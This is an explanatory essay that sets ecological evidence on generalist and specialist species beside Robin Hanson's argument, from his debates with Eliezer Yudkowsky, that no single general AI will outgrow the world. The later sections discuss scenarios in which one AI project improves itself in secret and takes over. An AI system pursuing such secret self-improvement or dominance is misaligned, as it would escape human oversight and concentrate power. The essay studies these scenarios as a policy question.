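# The generalist–specialist trade-off in ecology and the argument that no single general AI will dominate

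## The trade-off in ecology: what it says and how well it holds

In ecology, the generalist–specialist trade-off is the idea that a species able to live in many conditions does worse in any one of them than a species adapted to that condition. The usual summary is the proverb "jack of all trades, master of none". Biologists use it to explain why so many species are specialists, when a generalist would seem to have more places to live and more to eat.

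The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that one general AI system is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, because ability comes from many specific tools that many specialists improve. He argues mainly from tools, trade and innovation, and the ecological rule cannot prove or refute that argument. But ecology offers a long-studied case of generalists competing with specialists, and the rule is less reliable than the proverb suggests.

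### Niches and their breadth

A niche is the set of conditions and resources in which a species can sustain itself, such as a span of temperatures, a kind of soil or a group of host plants. Niche breadth is how wide a range of these the species can use. Generalists have broad niches and specialists narrow ones, but a species can be a specialist in one dimension of its niche and a generalist in another, so either label should specify the dimension. Refsnider, Carter and colleagues (2019) give the example of a butterfly that feeds and lays its eggs on one plant species yet tolerates a wide range of temperatures (*Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards?*).

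The mathematical ecologist Richard Levins proposed two formulas for measuring a species' breadth. Both give a breadth of N to a species that uses N resources equally. The simpler one squares the share of the species found on each resource, adds the squares and divides one by the total. A species split evenly between two resources scores 2, and one split three-quarters to one-quarter scores 1.6. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) applied this measure to the seasons in which Puerto Rican fruit flies appeared, using 21 collections, so the highest possible score was 21. *Drosophila melanogaster* scored 10.5 and *Drosophila repleta* 4.2.

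Much of the debate in ecology is about whether a generalist performs worse in a given niche than that niche's specialist, by how much, and why.

### Three claims under one proverb

People often run together three claims of very different strength:

1. A specialist outperforms a generalist within the specialist's own niche.
2. Specialists therefore exclude generalists from every niche.
3. No species can dominate many niches.

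The opening claim requires only that generality carry some disadvantage. For specialists to exclude generalists, every niche must also have a specialist that can survive on that niche alone. A pest that thrives only on wheat, for example, needs somewhere to live after the harvest. Some niches also have no specialist. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of how pathogens evolve to infect few or many hosts, report experiments in which generalists had the advantage when a host lacked its own specialist. They expect this advantage to be temporary, since a specialist will probably evolve to fill the gap.

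As for dominating many niches, a generalist could come second in every niche and still be the most numerous species across all of them. It could also simply pay no cost. Some species are certainly spread very wide. In Newman and Derbyshire (2020), in *The Evolutionary and Molecular Features of Broad Host-Range Necrotrophy*, a review of fungi that kill plant tissue and feed on it, the list of pathogens runs from species such as *Ascochyta rabiei*, with hosts in a single plant family, to *Rhizoctonia solani*, with hosts in 169. That is a count of hosts and leaves open how *Rhizoctonia* fares against a specialist on any one of them. Still, it is hard to square with the idea that specialists keep generalists out everywhere. (Humans are the most obvious candidate for a species that dominates many niches.)

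The founding papers made more careful claims than the proverb does. Levins asked why every species is not a flexible generalist, given that environments vary almost everywhere, and looked for the conditions under which breadth is an advantage. MacArthur and Pianka (1966), in *On Optimal Use of a Patchy Environment*, asked a different question, which was what prey an animal should try to catch. When food is plentiful, a predator can pass over a poor item because a better one will soon come along. When food is scarce, it should take what it finds. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described this result, that diets contract in plenty and expand in scarcity, as a basic tenet of the field. The result is about when an animal should be choosy, not whether a choosy species beats an unchoosy one, so later writers who cite the paper for the trade-off are stretching it.

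Later work on ecological specialisation usually starts from the review that Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno published in 1988. *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (Forister et al., 2012) found that subtler and more complex accounts were replacing theory based on simple genetic trade-offs between hosts.

### Two habitats, worked through

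An example in the manner of Levins shows why a penalty for generality does not determine whether specialists or generalists win. Suppose there are two habitats, A and B, each with a specialist whose fitness (the number of surviving offspring per parent) is 10 in its own habitat and 2 in the other. One possible generalist has a fitness of 7 in both habitats, and another has a fitness of 5 in both.

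| Type | In A | In B | Uses both equally (average) | Habitats alternate by generation (square root of product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Specialist in B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Generalist scoring 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Generalist scoring 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The generalist scoring 7 loses to the local specialist in both places. But if every individual has to use both habitats equally during its life, each specialist scores 10 in one and 2 in the other, averaging only 6, and the generalist wins. If habitat A instead makes up a fraction p of what each individual meets, the A-specialist averages 10p + 2(1 − p). This is above 7 when p is greater than five-eighths, so the A-specialist can win overall without improving in habitat B if habitat A is common enough.

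The generalist scoring 5 can outgrow either specialist if the whole environment alternates between A and B each generation. This is true even though it scores below the local specialist in each environment and below both specialists on average. Fitness multiplies across generations because the survivors of one generation are the parents of the next. Over two generations, a specialist's line grows by a factor of 10 × 2 = 20, or about 4.5 per generation, while the generalist's grows by a factor of 5 × 5 = 25, or 5 per generation.

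Levins saw that the best answer to an alternating environment may be a species that contains several kinds of specialist. A population made up half of A-specialists and half of B-specialists has an average fitness of 6 in either habitat, compared with the generalist's 5. This works only if each generation starts with equal numbers of both kinds, for instance because every parent produces both. If offspring copy their parents, the type that has just done well is over-represented when the habitat changes, and growth falls back to 4.5.

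On a graph of fitness in A against fitness in B, the generalist scoring 7 lies beyond the straight line joining the two specialists, and the generalist scoring 5 falls short of it. In Levins's model, generalists can lie beyond the line when the habitats are similar compared with what one individual can tolerate, but not when they are very different. Models of infectious disease give much the same result. Visher and Boots report that in these models specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist. That threshold of one half is where the line falls if each specialist scores nothing on the other host.

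### Where a cost of generality could come from

The example simply assumes the scores. Biologists have proposed two main reasons why a generalist should score below a specialist at all.

One explanation for the trade-off is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a gene that helps in one niche does harm in another. For example, an enzyme that breaks down the toxins of one host plant might work less well on those of a second. A species would then do worse on the second host if it kept the gene and worse on the first if it lost it. If all useful genes are like this, evolution will never produce a generalist that equals both specialists.

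The other does not require such a conflict. Most new mutations, including most useful ones, disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. In a specialist, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a generalist that benefits from the mutation only a fraction p of the time, because it meets the relevant niche only that often, the probability drops to about 2ps. Newman and Derbyshire take this formula from a 1996 model by biologist Michael Whitlock. For a mutation that raises fitness by 1%, the chance is 2% in the specialist, 1% in a generalist that spends half its time in the niche, and 0.2% in one that spends a tenth of its time there. Selection against harmful mutations weakens in the same way, so defects that matter in only one niche tend to accumulate in generalists.

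A generalist with twice as many niches may have twice the population and so produce twice as many new mutations, which cancels the halved chance that each one spreads. But Visher and Boots point out that a mutation takes longer to sweep through a large population, and that useful mutations arising in different individuals compete with one another. The generalist therefore still adapts more slowly than a specialist to a changing target, such as a host that keeps evolving new defences.

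The two mechanisms have been hard to tell apart in practice. Visher and Boots describe a long-running experiment in which bacteria adapted to a new food. After 20,000 generations the populations had lost much of their ability on other foods, and most of the loss came soon after they improved on the new one. Lines with unusually high mutation rates had lost no more than the rest. Both findings suggested antagonistic pleiotropy. At 50,000 generations another team tested the same lines on a wider range of nutrients and found that the high-mutation lines had lost more, as expected if harmful mutations were accumulating. With a virus grown on two types of animal cell, the better explanation depended on which cell type the virus had adapted to.

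### Mites, yeast and antlions

Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, tested the trade-off on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest. They took a stock population collected on wheat and set up ten lines that lived only on wheat, ten that lived only on barley, and ten that switched between the two every three generations. They then put females from each line on a clean plant and counted the mites after 14 days.

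On wheat, the switching lines' populations were about 46% smaller than those of the wheat lines after 45 generations, and about 42% smaller after 60. On barley, they did not differ significantly from the barley lines at generation 45 but were about 24% smaller by generation 60. Slower adaptation would produce such a late gap, since the switching lines spent only half their generations on barley. The evidence for a trade-off on wheat is weaker than it looks, because the switching lines had barely declined from the original stock. Most of the gap came from the wheat lines' improvement over that stock, which was not statistically significant when Skoracka and colleagues tested it alone.

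Specialisation did not always make the mites worse on the other crop, either. The barley lines did as well on wheat as the switching lines did, probably because their ancestors came from wheat. The switching lines also did best on two grasses that were new to them, although neither wheat nor barley had selected for this directly. On smooth brome, which none of the lines had met during the experiment, they produced about 24 times as many mites as the wheat lines and more than twice as many as the barley lines. They also did better than both on rye.

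Yeast experiments show the spread of outcomes better, because a laboratory can run many populations at once. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed 448 lineages, each with its own genetic barcode, for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some lineages lived in constant conditions, with either no stress or a fixed dose of salt or copper, while for others the dose changed every day. To judge the generalists, Fasanello and colleagues drew a line between the average lineage raised without stress and the average lineage raised under high stress. As in the two-habitat example, a lineage that falls below this line has lost some fitness by being a generalist.

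Just over half the generalists (58 of 105 in salt and 46 of 88 in copper) fell clearly below the line, meaning they did worse than a blend of the two specialists. Another 29% in salt and 39% in copper were too close to the line to call, and the remaining 16% and 9% were clearly above it. Fasanello and colleagues also report that fluctuating conditions could produce generalists able to outcompete specialists in the specialists' own environments, which is a stronger result than beating a blend of the two.

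The copper lineages also offer evidence about what causes the trade-off. Yeast that adapted to constant high copper lost no fitness in copper-free conditions, so there was little sign of genes that help in one environment and harm in the other. The copper generalists were still at a disadvantage. Fasanello and colleagues think they may have been adapting more slowly and were not yet fully adapted. Five hundred generations is a short time for yeast, and the experiment cannot show whether the slower lineages would have caught up or the few successful ones would have become common.

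In the antlion study, the generalist showed no visible disadvantage. Antlion larvae dig pits in loose soil and eat the ants that fall in. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of All*, Barkae, Scharf and colleagues (2012) compared two species from Israel: *Myrmeleon hyalinus*, which lives in many soils though mostly in sand, and *Cueta lineosa*, which lives only in fine soils such as loess. They placed larvae of each species in cups of sand or loess, waited for them to dig and dropped in an ant.

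| Species | Ants caught in sand | Ants caught in loess |
|---|---|---|
| *M. hyalinus* (generalist) | 90% | 83% |
| *C. lineosa* (specialist in fine soils) | 23% | 70% |

The specialist did much better in loess, its own soil, than in sand. When Barkae and colleagues gave its larvae a choice, about 80% settled in loess. The generalist still caught more prey in loess than the specialist did. A repeat experiment with new larvae and three ant species gave the same ranking.

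The specialist may still have advantages other than hunting ability. The tests took place at about 28°C, but *C. lineosa* lives in open ground under the desert sun, while *M. hyalinus* keeps to the shade. Barkae and colleagues suggest that the specialist may be better at surviving heat or hunger, or that its eggs and pupae may survive better in fine soil. If so, there is a trade-off, but along a different dimension of the niche from the one they measured. The experiment does rule out the simple version, in which a species that can hunt in two soils must be a poorer hunter in each.

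Larger animals are harder to experiment on. In *Reconsidering the Specialist-Generalist Paradigm in Niche Breadth Dynamics*, Peers, Thornton and Murray (2012) instead used nearly 1,900 location records to model where Canada lynx, which depend on snowshoe hares, and bobcats, which eat many kinds of prey, find suitable habitat. The textbook diagram gives the specialist a tall, narrow curve and the generalist a low, wide one, with the same area under both. Lynx did better on snow and altitude, but bobcats did better on most other variables and didn't show the lower peaks that the diagram predicts for a generalist. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because it infers performance from where the animals were found, but it suggests that the diagram is too simple even for two species that seem to be clear examples of a specialist and a generalist.

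### Why the trade-off is often missing

Visher and Boots conclude that trade-offs exist in some systems but are "far from universally observed". In viruses, where researchers have looked hardest for them, a strain's fitness on one host can be negatively correlated, positively correlated or uncorrelated with its fitness on another.

Part of the explanation may be that experimenters miss real costs. Laboratory populations usually live in simple surroundings with plenty of food, where a small handicap may not show. A cost can also fall on a trait that nobody measured, as may have happened with the antlions. Some trade-offs appear only late in adaptation. Visher and Boots describe yeast in which the strains that are best at one metabolic function are worse at others, so there is a limit to how well any strain can perform across them. Many strains are well short of that limit and can improve at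 several functions at once, facing the trade-off only when they reach it. Bacteria that evolved on a mixture of foods showed a similar pattern, keeping pace with specialists at first and falling behind later.

Visher and Boots discuss a review of evolution experiments that fits this account, since trade-offs appeared more often in longer experiments. Trade-offs were also more common when populations had evolved in uniform conditions, and when conditions varied from place to place instead of over time. Populations that had to reproduce in both environments often acquired mutations that helped in both. Poor measurement doesn't easily explain the absence of a trade-off in those cases. Organisms under pressure to be good at two things often seem able to do it, at least for a while.

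If generalism need not carry a penalty, the existence of specialists needs another explanation. Visher and Boots attribute it partly to generalists adapting more slowly and accumulating harmful mutations. Habitat choice also contributes. If an organism can seek out the niche that suits it, a mutation that helps there and has no effect elsewhere is enough to favour specialism, even without a penalty on generalists. There may also be more genetic routes to a good specialist than to a penalty-free generalist, which would give specialists more variation to draw on when conditions change. Over much longer periods, generalists seem to have the advantage, since specialist lineages tend to go extinct more often.

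## Hanson's argument that many specialised tools outcompete one general AI

Robin Hanson's case against a single dominant AI relies heavily on the fact that firms and workers constantly trade with one another, while species seldom do. He made the case at length in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about FOOM. In this scenario, one AI project starts small and improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

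They debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson (2011) reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He adds that this probably means little, because contrarians usually win such debates.

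Some arithmetic shows how extreme the scenario is. A project with a millionth of the world's resources would have to double about 20 times to match everyone else. To do that in ten weeks, it would have to double every three and a half days, while the world economy takes about 15 years to double once. Hanson's argument that this won't happen has four premises:

1. "Intelligence" is a name for ability averaged over many mental tasks.
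2. That ability comes mostly from a great many specific tools, and general insights add little.
3. Specialists who trade and share innovations improve faster than any self-sufficient group.
4. A small project that isolates itself gives up those gains.

### What the word "intelligence" refers to

Hanson defends premise 1 with a parody in his 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion*, which Arjun Panickssery reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's writing. In the parody, someone discovers a unified theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, his wealth and then the theory itself, until he can win any election or conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" covers countless different things that no single theory could improve. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is a similar kind of word. He allows that removing a general handicap, such as the effect of a drug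 that leaves someone barely able to think, can improve many abilities at once.

The comparison is loose because good hair and a good army have little in common except that people want them, whereas one organ produces all of a person's mental abilities. Hanson's other analogy, the city, is closer because a city is also a single working system. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson (2010) estimates that land and buildings around New York made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. It seems that anyone with a deep theory of what makes cities work could build a better city on an empty site and make trillions. Hanson thinks there is no such theory, because cities work well by getting lots of details right, and he says the same of minds.

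At Jane Street, Hanson added that a better-designed city in the desert would attract few people. But part of the reason is that nobody wants to move to a city before others have. This is less of a problem for an AI system, which can copy what others have written without persuading anyone to move. Yudkowsky made a related point in the debate when he imagined a system taking whatever content it wanted from the internet.

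A critic could also reply that a mind is more like a car than a city. A car has thousands of parts, but they work together to do one job, and a better engine improves every journey. If intelligence is also a mechanism with a function, someone who understood it could improve performance on many tasks at once. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that cars are powerful too but vastly simpler than brains, at least in their basic constructs. That is a reason to expect the mechanism to be hard to understand, but it doesn't show that no such mechanism exists.

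Yudkowsky's main evidence for a shared mechanism was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this shared element of the scores the general factor, or *g*. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson offers other explanations, such as clever people having children together, or some chemical resource that affects the whole brain. He has also argued that a general factor would appear even if the brain's specialised modules varied independently, because most tasks use many of them.

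Scores on different tasks can correlate even without a single general mechanism. Suppose a brain has 100 modules of independently varying quality, and a person's score on a task is the sum of the 50 modules that the task uses. Two tasks that draw their modules at random will share 25 on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. If each task used only 10 modules, the correlation would be about 0.1. Test scores therefore can't show whether a general mechanism exists, since one would produce the same pattern. If a chemical resource does explain the correlation, there is a general way to raise ability. The nearest equivalent for an AI is computing power, and Hanson answers that the advantages of silicon are available to every competing team.

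### Many small tools or a few deep insights

The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that most of the value of what people learn at school or at work, and of what companies know, lies in specific tools. Progress then comes in small steps, because even a large improvement to one small tool adds little to the total. If 1,000 tools contribute equally, doubling the value of one raises the total by 0.1%. His example is locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with the biggest jumps contributing only a small part of the overall gain. Similarly, in every academic field, including mathematics, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations.

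This is good evidence about innovation in general, but Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is a special case. Hanson accepts in the interview that researchers may have found only small improvements because they haven't yet reached the "mother lode", though he sees no particular reason to expect one.

At Jane Street, Hanson described the disagreement as one between architecture (the overall design of a mind) and content (the many particular skills and facts it holds). Yudkowsky argued that the design can't be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, "definitely not one" and "not a thousand". When Hanson objected that a takeover would need a series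 of powerful architectural insights, Yudkowsky said one or two seemed enough.

The genome's size limits what people inherit but not what they learn, and even 75 megabytes has room for thousands of small adjustments. If people learn most of their content, a machine with a better way of learning could acquire content faster than they do, as Yudkowsky expects. Hanson responds that there is no single skill of learning to improve, so a system much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which a small project could hardly manage.

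Yudkowsky also pointed to the many errors in human reasoning, and to the invention of science, as signs that better ways of thinking remain to be found. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, so errors needn't mean a bad design. He thought science required no change to the brain and became possible once enough people were communicating about enough work.

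Hanson bases his view partly on the career of Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then built Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Lenat's career is weak support for Hanson's view because, as Hanson admits, Cyc still didn't learn fast. Hanson suggests that it had too little content or the wrong kind.

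Hanson is more convincing when he says that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. That is evidence against a single insight leading to a takeover. But it also fits poorly with premise 2, because an old method that keeps improving with more hardware and data may be a very general one. He wrote this in 2011, before large language models, which are the obvious test of his argument.

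In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson proposes another test. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary the effort they put into the content of each, and measure how much each factor matters. An architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but will not let one team leap ahead, whereas one that improves it a hundredfold could.

### Trade, and what a secretive project gives up

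Premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. Hanson (1999) argues in the essay *Dreams of Autarky*, revised in 2001, that his fellow futurists expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. They imagine space colonies that import almost nothing, small factories that can make anything, and a "local singularity" in which one small group grows big enough to take over everything. Hanson observes that the real economy has instead become steadily more interdependent. People pay to ship parts and materials around the world because the gains from specialisation far outweigh the cost of transport, and specialists who work near one another are much better at improving what they do.

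Hanson also argues that economies grow together. An innovator who sells an improvement earns money for the next project, and the buyers can build on it. Each new generation of computer chips, for instance, is harder to design, but a richer world can spend more on designing it. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Some tools help to improve other tools, and sometimes these links form a loop, so that tool A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. In 2008 Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of such tools to improve one another repeatedly, in private, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

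The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart was right about much of what later made office work more productive, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically better even at improving tools. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

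One failed project is weak evidence. Engelbart's tools also still depended on people to do the thinking, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to think. Yudkowsky commented that the difference is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further.

Hanson also doubted that AI research worked like an economy. At Jane Street he said that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of what others had developed, much as species share genes only within themselves. If so, a project that did not trade with others would lose little.

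Yudkowsky added that computers run at about two billion cycles a second and neurons at about 200. A machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would complete a year of thought in about 31 seconds. Hanson accepted that machines could speed up the whole economy, but asked why one basement project should benefit more than all the others with similar computers. If self-improvement works nearly as well outside the project as inside it, the project gains little advantage over the others.

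That reply is convincing as long as rivals have roughly the same methods, but weaker if one team finds a much better method and keeps it secret. Secrecy also need not be as great a disadvantage as Premise 4 suggests, since a project can hide its own discoveries while still reading other groups' papers and buying their software. It would lose the money from selling its improvements and the help of outsiders who would have developed them further. A project with rich backers could do without the money for some time, but it would still lack the help.

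### How much of the argument is ecological

Hanson says he relies most on ideas from the study of economic growth, which he also applies to biology. He doesn't derive his conclusion in these essays and debates from a rule about generalist species. The AI Impacts interview mentions biological organisms, along with firms and nations, as examples of things that compete by means of "lots of little things".

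Hanson comes closest to the ecological idea in *Friendliness Factors*, a 2008 post that lists 15 influences on how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. One is niche density. If each competitor can adapt to a different niche, he writes, "they may all survive". This claim about coexistence doesn't require a generalist to do worse in any one niche. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, but thought cumulative advantage, in which earlier wins make later ones easier, mattered more for AI.

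*Dreams of Autarky* nearly reverses the analogy by treating biology as the source of self-sufficient creatures and the economy as the source of specialisation. Cells make most of what they need, and bodies require little more than food, water, air and warmth. When a reader, David Blenkinsop, objected that organisms depend on their ecology and have to make a living in their niches, Hanson (1999) replied in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* that he meant they were autonomous only relative to today's economy. In the original essay, Hanson also describes tools as making early humans "more general", able to live in an unusual range of environments. This generality came partly from a division of labour that made members of the tribe more dependent on each other, so a group can be a generalist because its members specialise.

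Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use biology more directly in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*. They also reject the idea of one mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everything else, and they expect AI to develop as plural and social if it follows the major transitions in evolution. But in some of those transitions, separate organisms merged into one, as when single cells gave rise to animals, so the precedent could equally suggest that many AI systems will combine into one.

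### The two habitats as two kinds of task

The two-habitat example from ecology can show the effect of adding trade. Suppose habitats A and B are two kinds of task, and the specialists and the better generalist are tools with the same scores as before.

| Arrangement | A tasks | B tasks | Average for equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialised tool does everything (here, A's) | 10 | 2 | 6 |
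| The general tool does everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Each task goes to its best tool | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An animal that encounters both habitats has to accept its own score in each, but a firm can send every task to the right tool. The firm therefore never has to accept a score of 2, and the general tool loses its advantage.

But the specialised tools keep their lead only under fairly good conditions. The general tool wins if choosing a tool and handing over the work takes away more than 3 points per task, or if more than three-eighths of the tasks go to the wrong tool, since at that error rate the specialists average only 7. If building a specialised tool uses resources worth 300 points and the tool gains 3 points per task, the tool must do 100 tasks to recover them. So even where specialists win most of the work, a general tool could keep the many tasks that are too rare or too hard to classify.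 All of this assumes that generality reduces performance, which the experiments on yeast and antlions show is not always true.

### Whether one project could still take over

Whether specialised tools beat general ones is a separate question from whether a single project takes over. Even if specialised tools were better at every task, one company could own all of them, along with the system that assigns the work, and so dominate without building a general AI. A dozen firms could also stay roughly level in a world where general systems won everywhere, with each firm running its own and copying the others' improvements.

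Premises 1 and 2 mainly support the claim about tools. They also make a takeover less likely, because a project that needs thousands of improvements can't get far ahead with one discovery. But to rule out a takeover, Hanson also needs premises 3 and 4, which depend on facts about competition that have little to do with how general a system is. In his 2008 list, information leaks and shared standards keep the gaps between competitors small, while unequal resources and the chance to grab something valuable first widen them. A world of narrow tools could have any mix of these factors.

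Hanson still expects machines eventually to do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and in a 2017 post in *Our Future* he suggests that an economy run by AI might double every month. Most software would have a narrow job even then, in his view, but some would do broad work such as management, investment, law and government. He thinks the danger of very effective systems pursuing the wrong goals comes mainly from the software that does this broad work.

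He also makes an exception for brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. An emulation wouldn't be very useful until it worked, but then it could do much of what the person could do. Hanson therefore finds a sudden gain plausible, because emulation would move existing abilities into machines instead of inventing them one at a time.

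## The human species as a counterexample

*Homo sapiens* seems to break the rule that generalists lose to specialists. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* describes it as a habitat generalist with the largest distribution of any land mammal. People live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, among animals whose ancestors began adapting to those places much earlier. If one general species could spread this widely, perhaps one general AI could overtake many specialised ones.

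Hanson and Yudkowsky record that Yudkowsky raised the point at Jane Street by asking why there weren't "twenty different species" that got good at different things. He granted that chimpanzees have skills people lack, such as drawing ants out of an anthill with a branch. But chimpanzees don't do better than people in any field of science, and he took this as evidence that intelligence doesn't come in many separate pieces. Hanson agreed that something had changed with humans, but doubted that further changes to the design of a mind could produce anything similar.

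### The Skeptic and the Believer

The fullest version of the objection is a dialogue from the 2008 debate, in Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008). Two observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what early humans might do with language. The Believer expects brains that build on one another's work to design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The Skeptic also doubts that brains could build anything, since they have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins.

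The Skeptic then argues from ecology that humans would die within a week without plants to eat, and that no single species ever "carries the burden of destiny" by itself. The Skeptic is right that people still depend on a great many other species, but this didn't prevent humans from becoming dominant. Farmers, for example, decide where to grow the crops they need to survive.

The Skeptic also expects humans to trade with chimpanzees, because of the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a person can gather 10 baskets of fruit or make 10 tools in a day, while a chimpanzee can gather 4 baskets or make 1 tool. The person is better at both, but in the time each takes to make a tool, the person could gather only 1 basket and the chimpanzee could gather 4. If they trade 2 baskets for each tool, the person can make 2 tools in a fifth of a day and exchange them for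 4 baskets, which would have taken two-fifths of a day to gather. The chimpanzee also gains, because it gets 2 tools for one day of gathering instead of two days of toolmaking.

The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution is worth. In the example, the person gains a fifth of a day, so the trade isn't worthwhile if arranging it takes longer than that. Ricardo's principle shows that a gain is available, but not that it will exceed the effort of dealing with the other party.

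The Believer doesn't know why chimpanzees should be at such a disadvantage when they share 95% of the human genome. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or a mind with one part missing can't begin growing rapidly at all, or humans had started on a series of genetic changes that chimpanzees hadn't. The dialogue shows that a sensible observer could have ruled out human dominance beforehand, using arguments much like those people now use about AI, but it doesn't explain why humans became dominant. When a commenter asked how this wasn't a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it was, and that the debate would have ended if it proved anything.

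### How a generalist can avoid the penalty

Most animals adapt to a niche with their bodies, and the same body has to serve in every niche they use. Thick fur that keeps an animal alive in the Arctic would be a burden in a desert, but a person can take off a fur coat. Tools and skills avoid much of this trade-off because people can set them aside where they don't help. A group that moves to the coast can also learn to fish without waiting for its genes to change.

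Some researchers say that humans specialise in a "cognitive niche". *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains that humans adapt to a wider range of environments than other animals mainly by thinking. An intelligence that can improvise takes a lot of resources to sustain, but natural selection favoured it because it could produce so many solutions. On this account, generality still requires extra resources, but only for the brain, and not again for each niche.

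Generalists' other disadvantage, slow adaptation, is harder to avoid. Someone who fishes one day in ten gets a tenth of the practice of someone who fishes every day. Human groups can avoid this by specialising. Roberts and Stewart (2018) review evidence from 300,000 to 12,000 years ago in *Defining the ‘generalist specialist’ niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens*. They argue that our species became a "generalist specialist", occupying many environments as a whole while particular populations specialised in some of the most extreme ones.

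One such population lived at Fa-Hien Lena, a cave in Sri Lanka. According to *Specialized rainforest hunting by Homo sapiens ~45,000 years ago*, people there hunted monkeys and giant squirrels from about 45,000 to 4,000 years ago without wiping them out, although such animals are easy to overhunt. Tree-dwelling animals make up a larger share of the remains than of the catch of almost any modern rainforest hunters, even those with rifles. Rainforest people at the Niah Caves in Borneo relied mostly on large hoofed animals, so each group seems to have learned how to hunt in its own forest.

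This account also makes humans a less clear counterexample, because their closest rivals may not have been specialists. Some researchers have seen Neanderthals as specialists in cold climates and large game. *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports that Roberts and Stewart instead found that Neanderthals hunted varied animals in many kinds of forest and grassland. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions* describes *Homo erectus* as a flexible generalist that lasted more than a million years. It never came to dominate as we have. If these readings are right, *Homo sapiens* replaced other generalists, and a broad niche wasn't enough for dominance. Roberts and Stewart accept that their proposal is a hypothesis, and that evidence of other human species living in extreme environments could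 disprove it.

### Hanson's reply: culture, copying and society

Hanson accepts that humans outcompeted every other species, but in *Debating Yudkowsky* he attributes this to culture and sees no need to explain it by a big advantage in brain design. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide ranges gave people more uses for it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it.

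A simple model shows how a small difference in copying could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed fraction of the skills it has. If it passes on half, the number of skills settles at 2. If it passes on 90%, the number settles at 10, and at 99% it settles at 100. Humans could therefore accumulate many more skills than apes without being more inventive.

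Archaeology offers some support. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, matched 479 dated records of human occupation in Africa, from 120,000 to 14,000 years ago, with reconstructions of the local climate. They compared a model in which people always tolerated the same conditions with one in which their tolerance could change. The data strongly favoured the second model in 91 of 100 repeats. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used forests and deserts. Hallett and colleagues see no sign that one widespread invention or a sudden gain in cognitive ability caused people's later success outside Africa.

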